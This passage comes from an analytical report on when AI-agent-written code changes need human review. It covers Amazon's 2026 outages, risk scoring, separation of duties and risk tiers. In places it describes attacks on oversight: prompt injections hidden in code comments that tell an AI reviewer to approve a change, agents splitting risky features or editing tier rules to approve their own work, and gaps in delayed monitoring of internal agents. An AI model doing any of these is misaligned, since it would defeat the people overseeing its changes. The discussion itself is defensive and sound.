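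The survey has no comparable figure for human-written code. A large company would probably have incidents linked to AI code even if that code were very safe. If it makes 10,000 AI-written changes in six months and one in 5,000 causes an incident, it has an 86% chance of at least one. The survey is good evidence that these incidents are common at large companies, but it does not show that AI raised the total number of incidents.

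For reverts, the data from one company therefore support the claim about totals, and the Faros figures suggest that it may also hold for incidents.

### Whether overloaded review lets more defects through

Human review has not kept pace with the number of changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Nijat, in *PR Review Time Is Up 441%*, summarises similar results from Faros, including a 31% increase in pull requests merged without review. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), DORA's 2025 report used Faros data to show that reviews were taking longer, so DORA and Faros are not independent evidence on that point.

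It is less clear whether the strain has let more defects through. If human review had been preventing many reverts, the share of changes reverted at the company should have risen as review became thinner, but it fell slightly. Better models or the new AI reviewers may have made up for the thinner review. The revert rate also excludes defects that nobody has found yet. The researchers concluded only that quality had not dropped suddenly.

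Xia and Miller found some evidence for the claim. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, developers modified agents' code sooner relative to human code. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with an increase of about 6% in the relative rate of modification. But this measure counts every kind of modification, including new features. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects with little review may also be less careful in other ways.

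Google's low revert rate may depend on its reviewers, who raise nearly twice as many blocking comments on AI-generated changes. If so, a company that adopts the same tools without such careful review could do worse. This makes the claim about overloaded review plausible, but no study here has tested it directly.

A company could test whether extra human review reduces failures by randomly choosing some agent-written changes for an additional, unhurried review, then comparing how many changes in each group later need a fix. If 3% of changes normally need a fix and the extra review halves that rate, about 1,200 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

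## Deciding which changes still need a person

Few companies have enough reviewers to read every change closely, and the evidence on failure rates is too mixed to justify reading only the changes that agents write. Companies need another way to decide which changes are worth a person's time to approve. Amazon faced this problem in March 2026, after a series of failures in its online shop.

### Amazon's lost orders

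Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours prevented shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reports about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

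The same report says that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped trigger the first outage. The second outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders. It began when someone changed production without using the formal process for documenting and approving changes. OpenClawAI, a blog that quotes the documents, adds that one operator could make this configuration change alone and that no software checked it beforehand.

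Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's technology, told staff that a "trend of incidents" had begun in the third quarter of 2025. According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Treadwell blamed updates that spread too widely and corrupted data that took hours to repair. In some cases, a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing, or people had bypassed it.

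Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. For each change to these systems, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-term safeguards, some using fixed rules and some using AI.

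Part of the reset enforced an existing rule requiring a second approval. To prevent engineers in a hurry from skipping that approval, the pipeline has to block any change without two recorded approvals, and nobody should be able to reach production by another route.

### What Amazon denied

Amazon and the press disagreed about AI's part in the outages. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents since 2025, but someone deleted it before the meeting. Treadwell reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes, according to an email described by Fortune (2026).

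Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a spokesperson's denial that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. These denials cast doubt on Wharton's account of new reviews by senior engineers.

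Most of these statements are compatible. An AI tool can contribute to an incident without writing any code, because an engineer can follow its bad advice and write the faulty change by hand. The reset applied to everyone who changed the 335 systems, so it didn't need a separate rule for people who use AI. The remaining dispute is whether AI-assisted changes explain the longer trend. The deleted line suggests that someone at Amazon thought so, but a draft can be wrong, and the reports don't include the number of incidents it covered.

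A rule covering only AI-written code would not have stopped the outage of 5 March. The reset's rules depended on what a change could damage, so they would have applied to the change that caused the outage if the system was one of the 335.

In the autumn, Amazon revised its guideline on what it expects of software engineers. Senior engineers debated how much it should say about AI and decided to focus on what would stay the same, an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Terkowitz calls counts of code changes and of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, "deeply flawed" as measures of work, but says managers may use them with care because they tend to rise with useful results.

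Such counts matter for review because a manager who rewards the number of changes gives engineers a reason to hurry their reviewers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Amazon employees had already run agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company removed in May. In the new guideline, Amazon also invites engineers to report where AI doesn't help, which the memo calls "a finding, not a failing". Osmonbekov mentions no new rule on who must approve a change.

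### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus argues that agents can now do everything companies want from code review. An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function, fix the faults it finds and rerun the tests, at any hour. It can also explain each change when it is merged, and the explanation may be fuller than a busy colleague's comments.

Such an explanation spreads knowledge only if someone reads it. Monperrus accepts that teams may lose informal conversations about code and suggests replacing them with mentoring and pair programming, in which two people write code together.

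Monperrus also thinks that letting agents write code and then requiring people to review it is a dead end. Overloaded reviewers hurry, so the employer loses both the speed of automation and the benefit of careful review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes reviewed by people fell without a rise in the share reverted, which offers some support for this view.

The third argument is about the time review takes. Monperrus estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, citing Google's study. That study measured 3.2 hours a week, or 8% of a 40-hour week. Developers reported six to ten hours to Newman and colleagues in 2026, which would be 15% to 25%, so the estimate may now be too low. But however long it takes, human review loses its value only if AI reviewers find the same faults that people would have found.

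The evidence for that is incomplete. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known problems in public software. The best agents resolve more than 80% of these problems, but a reviewer has to notice a problem that nobody has described. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although a language model can produce different verdicts on the same code.

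Monperrus answers several other objections:

- **Attackers can manipulate an AI reviewer.** They can hide an instruction in a comment or a variable name that tells the agent to approve the change. Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers do not have this weakness. This is a good reason to keep a person on code from strangers.
- **Agents may not understand a system's long-term design.** Monperrus replies that design documents and architecture reviews are better places to protect it. That works only if the company holds those reviews before an agent starts to write.
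- **A change can work correctly and still be wrong,** for example by collecting data that users expect to stay private. Monperrus would deal with this when people set the requirements and when they monitor the released product.

Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Agents would also call a person when they were unsure. The proposal is therefore less radical than its title, *The End of Code Review*, suggests, and how much human review would remain depends largely on how many changes count as high-risk.

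### The case for a person on every merge

Some organisations require a person to approve every change, as ING does before anything goes to production. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. The paper considers how an AI company could lose the ability to limit, audit, reverse or stop its own agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. It models a generic company from public documents, using methods engineers developed for fields such as aviation.

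Their model is a strong argument for reviewing every merge. Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI models to monitor their internal agents, but these examine a session after it has ended. OpenAI reports that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute delay. At Anthropic, people read about 30 summaries of flagged sessions a week. A change can therefore be merged before anyone sees a warning, and the reviewer may be the last person able to reject it.

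Requiring a second person to approve every change also prevents a misclassified change from skipping review. If only risky changes need approval, an engineer, an agent or an attacker with a stolen account can try to avoid review by making a dangerous change look harmless.

But a rule can stay in force while review gets weaker. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

1. Several safeguards loosen together. Staff grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never found anything and review more changes in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable, but the safeguards that should back each other up all weaken.
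2. The company installs a new model overnight, while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
3. Agents learn from code, tests and documents that earlier agents wrote. A repeated error then becomes part of the standard by which people judge new code.
4. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and checks whether the code matches it, instead of asking whether the code is right. This can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

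The researchers did not observe these effects inside a company, and they used a language model to help suggest them. Teams can guard against the fourth with little effort by having the reviewer read the original request and note what a correct change should do before reading the agent's explanation.

Volume is a harder problem. A team that has 40 hours a week for review and receives 240 changes each working day has two minutes for each change. If reviewers had to approve all 1,200 changes a week, they would read very little of what they signed. The rule makes most sense where there are few changes, or where the company employs enough reviewers for the code its agents write.

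### Sorting changes by risk

The alternative is to give reviewers fewer changes and more time for each. AWS advises companies to draw up a matrix that maps a change's technical scope and business impact to the approvals it needs. Both matter because a one-line edit can reach every customer, and a long edit may affect only an internal report.

Meta uses software to score the risk of each new change. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, which Meta's engineers published in 2024, describes models trained on past changes, including those that caused severe incidents. The company can hold back changes that score above a chosen level. With a fairly simple statistical model, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of severe incidents, and holding back the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%. With a language model, holding back the riskiest 5% would have caught about 26%.

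The scores are useful, but low-scoring changes still cause harm. If 0.5% of a company's changes caused an incident and Meta's results with the simple model held there, the rate would be about 0.85% in the riskier half and 0.15% in the safer half. A reviewer who read only the riskier half would see far more faults per hour than one who read only the safer half. But if the company reviewed only the riskiest 5% of changes, more than four-fifths of the incidents would come from changes that nobody had read.

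Meta also lets software approve the changes it judges safest. The very low incident rate among those changes, noted earlier, suggests that the software can identify a safe group.

A score can become outdated. A model trained on changes by people may wrongly score changes by agents, and an agent that gets faster approval for small edits may split a risky feature into ten harmless-looking parts. The software should therefore score all the parts of a feature together. People should also review a random sample of low-scoring changes, because otherwise the company will learn about scoring errors only from incidents.

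### Approval boards and separation of duties

In many large companies, a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that decides what may go live) approves changes. In *Accelerate* (2018), which presents the research behind Google's DORA surveys, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that teams which needed approval from an outside body delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service, and that their changes failed no less often.

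A survey can't prove that the boards caused the delays, since a company may create a board because its systems are already fragile. But there are good reasons to expect the result. Board members usually don't know the code, and a weekly meeting encourages teams to release many changes at once. If 2% of changes are faulty, a weekly batch of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and the team then has to work out which of the 50 caused the problem.

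DORA's finding is about approvers outside the team. Its researchers recommend review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests. A board may still help coordinate changes, for example by preventing two departments from replacing network equipment on the same night.

Companies often keep boards because they believe auditors require them. The usual requirement is separation of duties, which means that no one person can both make a change and put it into production unchecked. The main rules leave considerable freedom in how to achieve this:

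- The manual of the IRS, the US tax agency, lists authorisation, segregation of duties, risk assessment and classification of changes among its required controls.
- PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a review of a company's own software before release. If people do the review by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. Automated review is also possible.
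- SOC 2, a common audit of technology suppliers, expects a company to authorise, test and approve its changes, but does not require a board.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes companies listed in the US assess their controls over financial reporting. It does not prescribe how they review code.

A pipeline that blocks self-approval and records who approved each change can often provide the necessary evidence that duties are separated, though each company has to agree the details with its auditor. Agents make it easier to break that separation by accident. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, one person has controlled both steps, so the approver should be someone who did not direct the agent. If an AI reviewer is one of the checks, the change's author should not be able to alter its instructions.

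### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help a team decide which changes to review. It needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the change would cause harm after passing the automated checks.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer would detect the fault.
- *L* is the loss if the fault escapes.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but the team also pays *c*. The review is worthwhile when the reduction in expected loss is larger than its cost:

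*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 0.5% of changes would cause harm, a reviewer catches 30% of these faults, and a review costs $100. The break-even loss is 100 / (0.005 × 0.3), or about $67,000. Better automated checks raise this figure. If they reduce the share of harmful changes to 0.1%, review pays only for losses above about $333,000. Rushing reviewers also raises the figure, but by making each review less effective. If they catch only 10% of faults in the original example, the break-even loss triples to $200,000.

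A staged rollout reduces *L*. Suppose a fault would cost $2 million if it reached everyone. If the canary limits the fault to 1% of users, the loss is about $20,000 and the review saves an average of $30, less than it costs. If the change permanently deletes data for all users at once, the loss is the full $2 million and the review saves an average of $3,000.

This result depends heavily on the share of faults the canary stops. If it stops 95% of such faults and the rest reach everyone, the average loss is 0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $2 million, or $119,000, which makes review worthwhile. The canary has to stop almost 98% of these faults before skipping review saves money. A team should therefore skip review only when the likely faults are kinds its canary reliably detects, such as crashes and failed payments.

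The table applies the rule to some changes at the online shop, assuming that a reviewer catches 30% of faults. The figures are invented.

| Change | Chance of harm | Loss if it escapes | Average saving from review | Cost of review | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.30 | $20 | No |
| Split delivery, switched on for 1% of customers | 2% | $5,000 | $30 | $100 | No |
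| New code for charging cards, with a canary | 1% | $100,000 | $300 | $200 | Yes |
| An email about prices to 500,000 customers | 2% | $50,000 | $300 | $30 | Yes |
| Deleting old customer accounts | 1% | $3 million | $9,000 | $200 | Yes |

The split-delivery code needs a new decision before the shop switches it on for everyone, because the possible loss is then much larger.

The rule also helps decide whether to add a second reviewer. Suppose an outage like Amazon's on 5 March costs $1 per lost order, or $6.3 million, and one in 1,000 changes of a given type would cause it. The first review saves $1,890 per change on average. If the second reviewer catches only a tenth of what the first missed, because the two tend to overlook the same things, the second review still saves about $440. Two reviewers are easy to justify for such a change but would be wasteful for the help page.

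When reviewers' time is short, *c* is higher than their pay, because time spent on one change is unavailable for others. The team should then start with the changes where an hour of review saves the most. In the table, the email comes before the card-charging code because reviewing it saves as much and takes less work.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The team rarely knows *p*. Even if 600 changes of one type have gone live without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 harmless changes.

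It is often easier to calculate the failure rate at which review becomes worthwhile than to estimate the actual rate. If a faulty change could lose $2 million, a $100 review that catches 30% of faults is worth its cost when more than one change in 6,000 would cause that loss. The team then only has to decide whether it is confident that the true rate is lower. It usually can't be confident of that for a new agent or a system that few people understand.

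A team can measure *d* by planting known faults in some of the changes sent for review, with the pipeline set to block them whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers catch 6 of 20, the estimate is 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. In the example, that puts the break-even loss between about $37,000 and $167,000. The rule can therefore separate the help page from the account deletion, but it is unreliable for changes whose potential loss is close to the break-even loss.

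Rare disasters also make *L* easy to underestimate from a team's own history. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful changes cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million. The average is about $110,000, which makes a $100 review worthwhile in the example. But a team that has seen only the common kind will estimate the loss at $10,000 and stop reviewing. A team should include the worst plausible outcome in its estimate, using other companies' postmortems as well as its own.

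An average is also a poor guide when one loss could end the business. Knight Capital could not have made up for its $460 million loss by saving reviewers' time on thousands of harmless deployments. Any change that could cost more than the company can survive should need approval, regardless of the calculation. The company should also limit what the change can do, since a reviewer who catches 30% of faults misses most of them. Automatically blocking any configuration change that reached too many systems at once might have been enough to prevent Amazon's outage of 5 March.

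The rule also applies to each change separately. If an agent misunderstands a policy, it may repeat the error in 50 small changes, each too minor to require review. A person who reads a few of them at random may notice the pattern.

Finally, the formula leaves out what people learn from reading code. If nobody at the shop has read its checkout code, engineers will take longer to repair it. Suppose this adds 20 minutes to each of two outages a year, and each minute costs $2,000. That is $80,000 a year, or $20 for each of 4,000 changes, which would not justify a $100 review of every change but would pay for reviewing one in five. Within that sample, the same engineers should keep reviewing the same parts of the system, since reviewers are more useful when they know the code. Otherwise *d* will also fall, and the team will have nobody who can judge the high-risk changes it still sends to people.

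### Risk tiers

A team can't work out four numbers for every change, so it does the calculation once for each common type of change and assigns that type to a tier. Software can then set a change's minimum tier based on the files it touches, how many users it can reach at once and whether the team can reverse it. If a change fits more than one tier, the highest applies. Anyone may raise the tier, but only a person who neither wrote the change nor directed the agent may lower it. Changes to the rules for assigning tiers belong in the highest tier, because an agent that can edit those rules can approve its own work.

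Urgent repairs need a faster route. During an outage, one qualified person can approve a change in either of the top two tiers, and another reviews it within a day. Rolling back a recent change to a version the team knows is safe should need no approval.

AWS recommends tracking the number of changes and how long approvals take, and revising any process that is too slow or catches too few problems. If reviewers have approved 500 changes in one tier without an objection, either the changes are safer than the team assumed or nobody is reading them. The team can find out which by planting faults in some changes and checking whether reviewers catch them. The tiers below are a starting point, and the examples would differ at a bank or a hospital.

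| Tier | Typical changes | Safeguards that software enforces | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Low** | Wording, formatting and internal reports that the team can restore within minutes | Tests, security scans, an AI reviewer and a short canary | Reads a random one in 20 after release |
| **2. Moderate** | Ordinary features behind a flag, and small library updates | The same, plus a full staged rollout with automatic rollback | Reads one in five and every change with a high risk score before release, and is on call during the rollout |
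| **3. High** | Payments, logins, permissions, database structure, and settings that could reach every machine | The same, plus a rehearsed rollback and a limit on how many users each step can reach | A colleague who knows the system, and did not direct the agent, approves every change |
| **4. Critical or irreversible** | Deleting data, mass messages, large payments, regulated code, and changes to the safeguards themselves | A dry run, a delay, a small first batch and backups that the agent can't reach, wherever each is possible | Two people approve every change: one who knows the system and one who answers for the possible loss |
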